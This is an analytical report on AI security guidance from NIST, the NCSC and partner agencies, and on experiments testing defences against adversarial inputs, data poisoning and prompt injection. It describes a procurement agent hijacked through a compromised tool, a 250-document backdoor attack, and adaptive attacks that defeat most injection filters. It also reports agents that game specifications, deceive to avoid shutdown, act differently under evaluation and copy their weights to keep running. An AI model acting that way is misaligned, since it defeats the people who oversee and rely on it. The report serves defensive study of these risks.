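The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) did a similar exercise in July 2024, and its result provides an outside check. NIST publishes the Secure Software Development Framework, a list of practices for software makers, each containing one or more tasks. *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024) goes through version 1.1 of the framework and marks what it adds or changes for AI. Foundation models are large models trained on broad data. A dual-use one could also help with serious harm, such as making weapons.

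| | New | Amended | Unchanged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practices | 1 | 2 | 17 | 20 |
| Tasks | 6 | 3 | 39 | 48 |

The new practice is to confirm the integrity of data before using it to train, test or adjust a model. Of the two amendments to practices, one extends code protection to data, and the other adds model training to the environments that need protection.

Booth and colleagues left the wording of 39 tasks unchanged. They attached recommendations or notes about AI to 30 of these and added nothing to the other nine. One of the 30 already called for software makers to give customers a way to verify a release, and it now has a note about providing hashes or signatures for the model and its components. This is consistent with counting the 2023 provision on hashes as adapted.

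Some of the notes add very little. For example, the framework calls for management's commitment to secure development, and the added note recommends that leaders commit to secure development "involving AI models". Critics who complain of AI vocabulary have this sort of advice in mind. The figure of 30 therefore overstates how many tasks work differently for AI.

The six new tasks aren't all AI-specific either:

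- Monitor software for suspicious behaviour in development environments, which is conventional.
- Protect training data from unauthorised access and changes, which is adapted.
- Protect model weights in the same way, which is adapted.
- Analyse data for poisoning, bias and tampering before using it, which is AI-specific.
- Track where training data came from and record which data have no known origin, which is adapted.
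- Include adversarial samples in the training and testing data, which is AI-specific.

Under this classification, two of the 48 tasks (4%) are AI-specific. The share is close to that of the 2024 joint document and below that of the 2023 guidelines. NIST gives the task on poisoning high priority and the one on adversarial samples medium priority.

This gives limited support to the finding that existing standards already contain most of the necessary controls, because Booth and colleagues started from a software standard and looked for gaps in it. Starting from a catalogue of attacks might have produced a longer list of new tasks. They also excluded the deployment and operation of AI systems, so defences for a model in use appear only where they affect how developers build it. The check isn't fully independent of the joint guidance, since one of the six authors worked at CISA.

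NIST's wording is sometimes firmer than the 2023 guidelines'. The NCSC and its partners ask providers to consider the value of adversarial training, while NIST lists including adversarial samples as a task. An inspector could look for the samples, although NIST doesn't specify how many or what kinds. NIST also recommends testing a model again whenever developers retrain it or add new data sources, and setting criteria in advance for when to stop using it.

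Booth and colleagues acknowledge that their recommendations describe what to do but not how to do it. They write that NIST is considering adding a column with examples of how to carry out each task. Such examples are much of what critics of the joint guidance find missing from it.

### Control overlays and the Cyber AI Profile

Since 2025, NIST has been working on more detailed advice. US federal agencies choose security controls from its catalogue, SP 800-53, and an overlay adapts a selection of those controls to a particular use. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines overlays as "fully-specified sets" of controls with supplementary guidance. Waters (2025) reported in *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems* that the planned series of overlays would adapt the existing standard to vulnerabilities specific to AI.

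NIST plans overlays for generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, systems of several agents, and AI developers. For example, SP 800-53 already includes least privilege, and an overlay could specify how to apply it to an agent that reads email and what record would prove that the limits worked. The control would still be adapted, but an organisation would have much less to work out for itself. If NIST delivers this, the overlays will make the guidance more actionable, which is the second test, but will improve it less on the first.

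NIST had intended to issue a first draft of the overlays for comment early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In January 2026, NIST (2026) circulated only an annotated outline of an introductory volume and of the overlay on using and fine-tuning predictive AI. It asked for comments by 13 February, before writing the first public draft. At the end of May, the project's page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems COSAiS* (2025), still listed no overlay among its publications, and the only related publication there was a 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning.

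A planned mapping between SP 800-53 and the 2024 practices for AI developers depends on resources that NIST (2025) describes as "pending". The mapping would let a company that already follows the SP 800-53 federal controls see which of the AI practices those controls cover.

The Cyber AI Profile is broader. Organisations use NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to set priorities and assign responsibility, and the profile applies that framework to AI. An organisation could use the profile to decide what it needs to achieve and the overlays to choose controls. Crowell & Moring's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*, a law firm's note available by early February 2026, interprets the draft to mean that AI is a matter of cybersecurity governance. The six agencies behind the 2026 document on agents take a similar position. The profile was still a draft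 in early February 2026.

NIST's overlays are optional, and organisations can choose which suggestions to adopt. Some suppliers may have less choice. Crowell & Moring note that the Pentagon has often required compliance with NIST's cybersecurity standards, and expect it to consider the new AI documents when it writes its own security requirement.

### Detail in US federal documents

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, September 2026), a much larger study, also examined how much detail official documents give. It covered 684 US federal documents on AI whose last major activity was between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. It used an existing classification in which a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had scored each document's treatment of 24 kinds of risk. A score of 1 meant no mention, 2 a brief mention without specific measures,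 and 3 "good coverage", meaning explicit measures with clear procedures, usually at least a paragraph long.

Each risk was covered well by fewer than half of the documents that mentioned it. The highest share was for exposure to toxic content, which 17 of 38 documents (44.7%) covered well. Security vulnerabilities and attacks on AI systems were the most frequently mentioned risk, appearing in 332 documents, but only 73 (22.0%) covered them well. Risks from several AI systems interacting appeared in nine documents, one of which covered them well.

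This result does not clearly support the complaint that official advice is vague, because the sample differs from the joint guidance. It consists of laws, proposed laws, executive orders and other federal documents on every kind of AI risk. One is a bill on flood forecasting that mentions AI as a possible research priority and has little reason to explain how to secure a model. A law can also order an agency to write technical rules and reasonably leave the details to it. Hung and colleagues give each document equal weight, so a narrow bill counts as much as a major executive order.

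"Good coverage" is also an easier standard to meet than being actionable. The 2023 guidelines would almost certainly qualify because most of their pages cover security measures, but an inspector would find nothing definite to check under five of their 17 headings. Hung and colleagues caution that their scores measure how detailed a document is, not whether its measures are feasible or effective. They also want the language model's scores to be validated more extensively. Before the full classification, the project had compared several models with human experts on only six documents.

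The study is more useful for its account of why officials leave guidance unspecific. Detailed rules let organisations predict what a regulator will demand, but they can lock in the wrong remedy. Flexible rules last longer but are easier to evade. Hung and colleagues describe documents with instructions for agencies to plan for security vulnerabilities in AI systems but no criteria for judging the plans. They accept that this brevity may be deliberate, or may be what they call symbolic governance, in which officials acknowledge a risk without setting terms that anyone can carry out or enforce. They add that length and specificity alone can't show which it is.

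## What the agencies say about autonomous agents

The 2023 guidelines come closest to addressing agents in one bullet on secure design, about AI components that "trigger actions", such as changing files or sending output to other systems. The NCSC and its partners ask providers to apply "appropriate restrictions to the possible actions", with fail-safes "if necessary". Providers have to decide for themselves which actions to restrict and what a fail-safe would do.

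Six agencies returned to the subject in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published on 1 May. It contains 140 bulleted recommendations, mainly about agents built on large language models. Such an agent combines a model with tools, outside data, a memory and software that runs the model repeatedly. The model proposes a step, the software carries it out, and the result becomes part of the model's input for the next step. Some agents can also start other agents to handle parts of a task.

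### The five groups of risk

The agencies sort the risks into five groups and illustrate each with an invented case. Privilege risks arise when an agent has more access than it needs or when someone steals its identity. In one example, a calendar bot can read everybody's meetings although it needs only those of the person asking. Agents prove their identity with secret keys, so a thief who copies a key can act as the agent.

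Design and configuration risks come from decisions made at set-up. In the agencies' example, a company uses an agent to sort customer support requests and look up accounts. The company adds another supplier's scheduling component without reviewing its access, and the system checks permissions only at start-up. An attacker who takes over the component can use the permission checked at start-up to reach account functions that should need a new check for every request. The attacker then moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

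Behaviour risks arise when an agent acts unexpectedly or someone persuades it to cause harm. In one example, an insider asks a patching agent to update every machine and, "while you are at it", to clean up the firewall logs. The agent has write access across the file system, so it deletes the logs even though the insider is not in the privileged IT group.

Structural risks come from the connections between agents, tools and the outside world. One agent may produce a false answer that the next accepts as fact. Models also choose tools by reading their descriptions, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that tools with persuasive descriptions get chosen more often. Accountability risks make a failure hard to explain afterwards. Agents can respond differently to identical prompts, and a bad payment may result from decisions by several agents with separate logs.

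The groups overlap. The firewall case is in the behaviour group, but it is also a privilege problem, because the agent could not have deleted the logs without write access to them. Anyone who runs cloud services will recognise most of the privilege and configuration risks. Much of what is specific to AI is in the behaviour group, and some is in the structural group. For example, an agent may choose a tool because its description sounds convincing, which an ordinary program would not do, although ordinary programs can also pass each other wrong data.

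### A procurement agent as a confused deputy

For privilege risks, the agencies describe an organisation that lets an agent manage purchase approvals and correspondence with suppliers. The attack develops as follows:

1. To avoid delays, the organisation gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. It reviews these permissions only when it first deploys the agent.
2. Other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's outputs and trust its actions.
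3. An attacker compromises a low-risk tool that the agent uses.
4. The attacker sends carefully worded requests, and the agent carries them out with its own access. The attacker can now change contracts and approve payments, which an ordinary user couldn't do.
5. The audit log shows a trusted agent approving payments, which is its job, so the organisation is slow to notice.

The agent can pass every identity check in the fourth step. It has a genuine key, it is on the organisation's list of approved agents, and its connection to the payment system is encrypted. These measures identify the program requesting the payment, but not who caused it to make the request.

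Least privilege limits what the attacker can gain. If the agent could only prepare payments for a person to approve, the attacker could do no more than add a draft payment to the queue. However, an agent that approves payments itself is still a confused deputy for any payment it has the authority to approve.

David C's rule, that a model should have only the privileges of the party whose text it is processing, would go further. The agent couldn't approve payments while it was handling output from the low-risk tool. The agencies don't recommend this rule. Their closest advice is to divide work among agents with roles such as "Reader", "Orchestrator" and "Actuator". A reader could then handle outside text without being able to make payments. But the agencies don't specify what a reader may pass on, and an instruction hidden in an invoice could end up in the reader's summary. They also write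 that agents should consider how far to trust each source of data, which leaves the decision to the model that the attacker is trying to mislead.

### Counting the recommendations

The main recommendations are 108 bullets on designing, developing, deploying and operating agents. Another 14 concern future risks, and 18 are in an appendix. The bracketed figures in the table are the number of provisions that are also actionable.

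*Main provisions of the May 2026 document, with actionable ones in brackets (this reference's own count)*

| Stage | Provisions | Conventional | Adapted | AI-specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 14 (9) | 7 (5) | 5 (3) | 2 (1) |
| Development | 34 (17) | 9 (7) | 13 (6) | 12 (4) |
| Deployment | 23 (10) | 10 (4) | 12 (5) | 1 (1) |
| Operation | 37 (19) | 18 (11) | 12 (7) | 7 (1) |
| Total | 108 (55) | 44 (27) | 42 (21) | 22 (7) |

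About 41% of the main provisions are conventional, 39% are adapted and 20% are AI-specific. The AI-specific share is well above the 8% in the 2023 guidelines when counted by sentence and bullet, and a little below the 25% in the 2025 document on data. Classifying provisions by the attack or failure they address, instead of by the control, would raise the AI-specific share to about 48%. Most of the advice on human approval and gradual increases in autonomy would then count as AI-specific, because it guards against learned behaviour going wrong.

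The more specific a provision is to AI, the less likely it is to be actionable. By this count, 61% of the conventional provisions pass the second test, against 50% of the adapted ones and 32% of the AI-specific ones. Many of these judgements could go the other way, but reversing the order would take quite a lot of changes.

Most of the AI-specific advice is also for the people who build agents. Of the 48 provisions on design and development, 14 are specific to AI, compared with 8 of the 60 on deployment and operation. A company that buys a finished agent can't retrain it on simulated attacks, but it can ask the supplier whether anyone has done so.

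The agencies label the 18 bullets in the appendix "cyber security prerequisites", and 17 of them are conventional. The exception is a recommendation that designers build in enough transparency to detect signs of deception. Of the 14 bullets on future risks, 6 are conventional, 6 are adapted and 2 are AI-specific. With both groups included, 48% of the whole document is conventional. Separating ordinary prerequisites from the rest is an improvement on the 2023 guidelines, which mix the two, but the separation is incomplete, since least privilege appears twice in the appendix and three more times in the main recommendations.

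### What an operator can carry out

The best provisions specify what an operator should set up and make it obvious how to test it. One recommends replacing permanent secrets with credentials that expire when a job is complete, so that a thief who finds one later can't use it. An inspector can test this by listing the agent's credentials and checking when each one expires.

Another provision is to keep a registry of trusted agents, which the organisation should regularly compare with the agents actually running. If the registry contains 40 agents and a search finds 43, someone has to explain the other three. They may be helpers that an existing agent started, or they may belong to an intruder. A related provision would deny all three access until they are explained.

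The firewall case has two direct remedies. Operators should isolate agents so that they have no write access to logs, and should hold any request to delete logs until a person approves it. An inspector can check this by asking the agent to delete a test log. The agencies also want human approval before actions where mistakes would be serious, such as system resets and deletion of critical records. Approval works only if the reviewer has time to read each request, but the agencies set no limit on how many requests one reviewer should handle.

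The advice on credentials, the registry and logs would suit any automated service. The main change for agents is the approval step, since a conventional program doesn't decide for itself which records to delete.

### What an operator would have to invent

One of the provisions on managing inputs is that developers should "validate context to ensure the system correctly interprets intent before execution". Suppose a finance manager tells an agent to clear out the old supplier accounts before the audit. The manager might want them archived, closed or deleted, and "old" might mean unused for one year or for seven.

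Someone would first have to invent a way for the agent to set out its interpretation before acting, for example as a list of accounts with a proposed action for each. The operator then needs something to compare the interpretation with. The manager's sentence can't be used for this, because its ambiguity caused the problem. Asking the manager would work, but that is human approval, which other provisions already cover. A second model could check the first, though it might make the same mistake. The operator also has to decide which requests to check, since few people would use an agent that queried every instruction.

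To show that the check works, someone would have to collect ambiguous requests, record what each requester meant, and measure how often the agent misunderstood the request. The operator would still need to choose an acceptable error rate, which should presumably be lower for deleting accounts than for sorting them.

Under the provision on goal drift, operators should compare an agent's "active objectives" with approved specifications before it acts. Administrators already check servers in a similar way, by comparing current settings with an approved copy, and this shows any difference exactly. But a language-model agent usually has no setting that contains its objective. Its next step depends on the original instruction, a plan that changes as it works, a growing record of results and the model's weights.

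An operator could require the agent to write down its goal before each action, but would then need a way to compare that text with the original goal. A measure based on shared words might accept "Pay all approved invoices by Friday, skipping second checks that cause delay" as a match for "Pay all approved invoices by Friday", while a stricter one might stop the agent whenever it rephrased its task. If an agent takes 2,000 actions a day and the comparison wrongly flags 1% of them, staff will have to deal with 20 needless interruptions a day. The operator would also have to establish that the written goal is the one guiding the agent's actions, since the agencies warn elsewhere in the document that agents may misrepresent what they are doing.

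The guidance also says operators should lower an agent's trust score after abnormal behaviour, but it doesn't give a scale, a starting value or a rule for what an agent loses at each level.

### Failures without an attacker

Ordinary security advice mostly assumes that someone is attacking the system or has made a mistake in running it, but some of the behaviour risks can arise without either. One is specification gaming, which means achieving a stated goal in a way that defeats its purpose. The agencies give the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime. If installing security updates takes the system offline, the agent can increase uptime by disabling them, which leaves the system open to attack.

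The agencies recommend adversarial testing to detect such behaviour, training that rewards security as well as performance, and explicit "do-not-do" rules for agents. A rule against disabling updates would help here, but someone has to think of the shortcut before the agent finds it. Removing the agent's access to the update settings would be more reliable. In this case, as with prompt injection, a familiar security control can address a failure specific to AI. Restricting access works less well when the agent needs that access for its job.

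According to the agencies, some AI systems have shown that they can deceive strategically, such as by giving false information or hiding their capabilities. An agent might misrepresent its actions to avoid being shut down, or conceal a vulnerability it has found. The agencies cite no study for these claims, so a reader can't tell how often this happens or under what conditions.

An agent's account of its own work isn't sufficient evidence. The agencies recommend several independent monitoring systems that compare the agent's reports with system logs. If an agent reports that it only read a file but the storage server recorded a change, investigators should start with the server's record. This is one of the more useful adapted provisions, and investigators can apply it without deciding whether the agent meant to deceive.

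The agencies also warn that agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation. Ordinary software can do this too, as when Volkswagen's diesel cars recognised emissions tests, but engineers had written code for that purpose, and investigators could look for it. A learned model may contain no such code. The document proposes varying the test conditions, including the timing and whether other agents are present. Different results would suggest that the agent's behaviour depends on those conditions. If the results all agree, the agent may behave consistently, or it may have treated every version as a test.

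### Immature standards and low-risk tasks

The agencies write that standards for agents are immature and that security tools have gaps. Existing evaluations can give different results after small changes in wording, and they cover only some of the conditions in which organisations use agents. The agencies say these limitations can make reliable validation of an agent's security "nearly impossible".

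This weakens some of the agencies' own advice. Six of the 22 AI-specific provisions in the main recommendations consist of testing or evaluating agents, for example by assessing whether an agent can get around its safeguards. An operator can run these tests and still learn little about how the agent will behave later. The advice on threats has a similar problem. The agencies tell operators to base their threat models on catalogues such as MITRE ATLAS, which they present as up to date for agents, but in the part on future risks they write that ATLAS focuses on weaknesses of language models.

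The agencies mainly advise organisations to limit what they use agents for. They recommend using agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never giving them broad access to sensitive data or critical systems. They also suggest considering whether a repetitive task could be simplified or dropped instead of automated. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated the low-risk rule for individuals on 11 August, when it linked a real incident to specification gaming.

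The rule is sensible when nobody can test agents reliably, and it protects against failures that no one has anticipated. But the agencies don't define "low-risk". They recommend rating each action by its likely impact, likelihood and reversibility, but set no threshold. Approving purchase orders, for example, may look like routine office work, but someone could misuse the agent that does it. The rule also fits awkwardly with the rest of the document, which is partly for critical infrastructure and includes approval procedures for "high stakes actions".

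In September, the NCSC published *One does not simply defend agentically*, a post on using agents for cyber defence. ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* describes the post's framework for estimating how risky a defensive action is. The lowest-risk actions are often those where the agent advises a person and changes nothing itself. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, said more research was needed on proving that supposedly low-risk actions really are. For example, blocking an unused network route is safe only if the organisation knows every route its customers use. One of his research questions is whether AI could identify those routes from traffic logs.

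### The NCSC's interim advice of August 2026

The NCSC published more detailed advice on agents on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI systems acted without authorisation. The advice is a blog post from the NCSC alone, not joint guidance. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that formal guidance will eventually replace the post.

The advice is mainly for organisations that build environments for highly autonomous agents. Turner describes it in detail in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*. Organisations should first decide how much autonomy a task needs. The NCSC distinguishes three arrangements: people approve each action beforehand, watch the agent and intervene when necessary, or leave it to work without review. Organisations should also write down what is outside the agent's scope, including "red lines"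 it must not cross.

The clearest advance is on isolation. In May the agencies had asked operators to "implement isolation and segmentation", which gives an inspector nothing definite to look for. The NCSC now wants agents always to run in a sandbox, and it describes four levels of network access. Heaton (2026), in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*, sets them out:

1. The agent can reach the whole internet.
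2. It can reach only destinations on an approved list.
3. It can reach only the service that runs its model.
4. It has no external access, and the model runs inside the sandbox.

An operator can find out which level applies by trying to open connections from inside the sandbox. The levels also show how an agent's job limits its security. A procurement agent that has to email suppliers can't work at level 3, so the best it can reach is level 2. An attacker might then send out stolen contracts through an approved destination, such as the mail server. According to Turner, the NCSC has a similar four-level scale for computing equipment, from an agent that shares a machine with other work to one with dedicated hardware.

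The advice on credentials has also become more specific. The NCSC suggests that a proxy, a program through which the agent's requests pass, could add the credentials after a request leaves the agent. A hidden instruction on a web page then can't make the agent reveal its payment key, because the agent doesn't have it, so the attacker can't take the key and use it elsewhere. This doesn't solve the confused deputy problem, because the attacker may still get the agent to send a harmful request, and the proxy will add the key as usual.

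The NCSC also wants organisations to be able to halt an agent immediately. Ending the agent's main program may not be enough, so the controls should also cut its network access and its connection to the model. A team could rehearse and time this. Another suggestion is to run early experiments during office hours, when more staff are watching, before letting agents work overnight or at weekends.

Most of this advice is adapted or conventional. One of the few AI-specific points concerns the context window, the limited amount of text a model can take into account at once. During a long task, software may compress earlier text to make room, which can remove an instruction such as "do not contact suppliers". The NCSC therefore suggests repeating critical instructions. Operators can check whether the compressed text still contains them. The NCSC also warns against relying on prompts alone.

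The NCSC's August advice also covers some higher-risk uses, which the six agencies had told organisations to avoid in May. The NCSC recommends human oversight and technically enforced limits for these uses, and considers a disconnected environment the most robust choice for particularly high-risk activities. This advice is more useful to an organisation that has decided to go beyond low-risk tasks than being told not to.

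### US practices for control incidents

On 16 October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA published ten practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, which the agencies call "super intelligence" (SI) agents. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) notes that the practices are voluntary. All three agencies belong to the US government, so this isn't joint guidance between countries either.

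The most distinctive part is the definition of an "SI control incident". National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that one occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. An action counts as uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it. The AI system is therefore the source of the incident, rather than the target as it would be in an ordinary cybersecurity incident.

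An agent that disabled security updates to improve its uptime could therefore cause a control incident. The procurement case wouldn't qualify, because an attacker's requests led to the payments, and actions caused by prompt injection are excluded for the same reason. The distinction may help a laboratory investigate, since a misbehaving model and a successful attack need different remedies. It is less useful to a company that finds an unexplained payment and doesn't yet know whether an attacker caused it.

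Many of the recommended preparations are familiar, including least privilege and strict lists of permitted network destinations, but the agencies also tell organisations to design controls on the assumption that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". They want organisations to restrict the ways an agent could keep running after someone stops it, such as copying its own model weights. In May, the six agencies treated an agent's ability to evade safeguards as something to assess. NIST and its partners now want organisations to plan for it before training starts, and to start training only when their leaders are satisfied with the result of a risk assessment.

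## Experiments on manipulated inputs, poisoned data and prompt injection

A provision can be specific to AI and actionable but still do little good, because the control it names may not stop the attack. Researchers have tested many of the controls the agencies recommend, and the results depend heavily on how hard the testers tried to defeat them. In a static test, testers replay a fixed list of known attacks. In an adaptive test, the attacker knows how the defence works and keeps adjusting the attack until it succeeds or the budget runs out. Defences that stop nearly every attack in static tests often fail in adaptive tests.

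### Adversarial training

The NCSC and its partners asked providers in 2023 to consider "the value of using model hardening (such as adversarial training)" when they choose a model. For an image classifier, adversarial training means looking for the weights w that minimise the average, over all training pictures, of

max L(w, x + δ, y), where no |δᵢ| exceeds ε.

Here x is a picture, y its correct label and δ a change to its pixels. L measures how wrong the model's answer is, and ε limits how far each pixel value may move. In practice, the developer repeats three steps:

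1. Search for the small change to a picture that makes the model most wrong.
2. Adjust the weights so that the model labels the changed picture correctly.
3. Search again, because the new weights have new weak points.

*Auto-ART* (2026), a review of research on adversarial robustness, gives the standard test as ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures. This means an attacker may change each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, by at most 8. Most researchers now measure robustness with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attack methods. Its creators retested more than 50 defended models with it, and in most cases the original figures had overstated robustness by more than 10 percentage points. AutoAttack gives developers a common way to measure robustness, which the agencies did not offer. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 robust models published between 2018 and 2024 that have AutoAttack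 scores for the CIFAR-10 test.

Adversarial training has held up better than most defences. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes it as still robust in adaptive tests, though it scales poorly to large models and makes them less accurate on ordinary inputs. The protection also doesn't carry over to other kinds of manipulation. A model trained to withstand tiny changes to every pixel may still misread a stop sign with stickers on it, because stickers change a few pixels by a lot.

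Some defences mathematically guarantee that no change below a certain size can alter the answer. According to the same work, that size is typically smaller than changes a person wouldn't notice, and these defences need a lot of extra computing.

The experiments therefore support the 2023 advice for a small classifier whose developer knows what kind of manipulation to expect. They also reveal a problem with NIST's firmer version, which lists adding adversarial samples to the training data as a task. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) points out that training on a fixed set of adversarial samples quickly fails against adaptive attacks. Only training that searches for new attacks as the model changes has given meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of attack included in the search. An inspector who finds adversarial samples in the training data can't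 tell from them which kind of training the developer used.

### Detecting adversarial inputs

The 2023 guideline on monitoring inputs suggests that providers might also detect adversarial inputs explicitly. A detector is usually a second model or a statistical check that looks for signs of manipulation. But an attacker can search for an input that fools both the classifier and the detector.

Researchers had repeatedly broken such defences before the agencies published their advice. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* recounts that, in an early study, researchers evaded all ten detection methods they examined. Others broke seven of nine defences accepted at a leading 2018 conference, and a later group broke all thirteen it chose from 2018 to 2020. More recently, *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) reports that adaptive attacks can also get past state-of-the-art defences that alter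 a model's outputs to mislead anyone probing it.

There are partial exceptions. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) compared defences against patches, which are patterns an attacker places in a scene to confuse a system that locates objects in pictures. Adaptive attacks defeated many of the defences, but one, PAD, was largely unaffected. This may be because PAD looks for properties that patches need to work, so removing them weakens the patch. Someone might still find a better attack on it.

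Records of past queries can also help. An attacker without a copy of the model often has to send it many slightly different inputs, and *Dashed Line Defense* notes that detecting such queries limits how many the attacker can make. This partly supports the 2023 advice on logging inputs and controlling the query interface, and the 2024 advice on alerts for "oracle-style" attacks. Detection helps much less against an attacker who can prepare the attack on a copy of the model.

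Logging is therefore sound advice, but the suggestion to detect adversarial inputs has weak support. A provider that buys a detector should at least ask whether anyone has tested it against inputs designed to fool it.

### Poisoning and the amount of clean data

In their 2025 document on data, NSA and its partners suggested adding clean training data to reduce the poisoned share. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) tested the assumption behind this advice, that poisoning is less effective when the poisoned share is smaller. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities trained 72 language models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training data.

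The documents were meant to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger phrase. Here, the model would write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. Larger models need more training text, so the 13-billion-weight model was trained on about 260 billion tokens and the smallest on about 12 billion. The same 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's. If the attack's strength had depended on this share, the attack should have been far weaker on the largest model.

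The poisoning attack worked about equally well on models of every size tested. Souly and colleagues measured success by the rise in perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is, and counted a rise of more than 50 as noticeable damage. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 it raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size. Halving or doubling the clean training data for the two smaller sizes made little difference.

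They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the later and much smaller round of training that adapts a model to a task. The backdoor made Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had minimal effect, and the number of poisoned examples again largely determined the result.

This weakens the advice on adding clean data. NSA and its partners gave that advice only for datasets with few poisoned examples, but 250 documents among 260 billion tokens surely counts as few. The timing of the clean data may matter more than the amount. In a smaller experiment, Souly and colleagues installed a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, then continued training on clean text alone. The backdoor slowly faded, at a rate that varied with how they had mixed in the poisoned data. Further training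 on clean data might therefore help a developer who suspects poisoning, although the experiment doesn't show how much would be enough.

The study has important limits. Gibberish is easy to produce and notice, and more complex behaviour might require more poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether backdoors from the initial training survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant, and they call earlier findings on this inconclusive. Their largest model was also small by the standards of leading AI companies. Some poisoning has no trigger, and an attacker who wants to bias a model's everyday answers about a company might have to outweigh a lot of honest text, in which case the poisoned share of the training data could matter.

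### What a hash leaves unchecked

The agencies' most concrete advice on data integrity is to record cryptographic hashes. To see what this covers, consider a poisoned web page:

1. An attacker publishes the page.
2. A company collecting training data downloads it and records its hash.
3. Months later, a developer computes the hash of the stored copy.
4. The two hashes match, and the developer trains on the page.

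The match shows that nobody changed the copy between the second step and the third, but the attacker had finished before then. A hash is calculated from a file's bytes regardless of their meaning, so a poisoned document has as valid a hash as a harmless one. A digital signature also identifies who vouched for the file, but that person may not have read it.

Hashes stop an intruder from replacing stored data unnoticed, and they defeat the attack through lapsed domains. But the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment would pass every hash check if an attacker had published them before the data was collected.

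The source checks recommended in 2025, such as copying Wikipedia's pages in random order or freezing edits until review, start earlier than hashing and address the gap it leaves. But the experiment implies that they need to limit the number of poisoned documents, not just the share. If a check removes 99% of poisoned documents, an attacker who plants 1,000 gets 10 through, which is probably harmless, but one who plants 25,000 gets 250 through, however large the dataset is.

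An attacker may be able to plant that many poisoned pages. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, or about 0.27% of Dolma, a commonly used training dataset. That is well over a thousand times the poisoned share of the training data for their 13-billion-weight model. Nobody appears to have tested how many poisoned pages would get past random copying or frozen edits.

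The experiment is more encouraging for another 2025 recommendation, training an ensemble of models on separate parts of the data. If 250 poisoned documents fall at random into five equal parts, each model sees about 50, and the attack failed in the experiment with twice that many. The attacker would need around 1,250 documents to reach 250 in every part. These figures are only arithmetic, since Souly and colleagues didn't train ensembles. Few companies would want to pay for five large language models, each trained on a fifth of the data, but the advice looks much more practical for small classifiers.

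Some AI systems also look up documents when they answer a question, so an attacker can poison those documents without touching the system's training. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) tested a multi-layered defence for such systems and found that it failed against an attacker who had read its specification.

### Filters and training against prompt injection

For language models, the 2023 guidelines recommend "appropriate checks and sanitisation of data and inputs", and the 2024 document lists prompt injection among the attacks these checks should reduce. A company following this advice will probably buy a filter or choose a model trained to ignore injected commands.

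Nasr and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, ran adaptive tests on twelve published defences of this sort. Most target prompt injection, but RPO and Circuit Breakers are mainly for jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get a model to produce forbidden material.

| Approach | Defence | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Wording the prompt to emphasise the real task | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
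| | RPO | 96% to 98% |
| Training the model on attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | 100% |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Detecting attacks with a separate model | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Running a hidden check that attackers shouldn't know about | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |
| | Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every case |

Static attacks had produced very different results. On AgentDojo, which simulates office, banking and travel tasks with hostile text in the data, they succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign. A buyer who saw only those figures would have thought the problem was almost solved.

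Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected group of tasks and defences, their automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants collectively succeeded every time. Combining several detectors didn't stop the attacks either. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that a separate group bypassed eight defences against indirect injection, each more than half the time. It argues for combining detectors that work in quite different ways, so that an attacker would have to evade them all at once. That may make attacks harder, but earlier failures of combined defences are a reason to want adaptive tests first.

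These figures overstate what an ordinary criminal could do. The testers assumed attackers had a lot of computing power, and some of their attacks used the detector's own confidence scores as feedback. They also tested each defence on its own tasks, so the percentages can't be used to rank the products. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers. The experiments suggest that input checks can serve as an extra layer but are too weak to be the main protection.

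### When a low success rate is still too high

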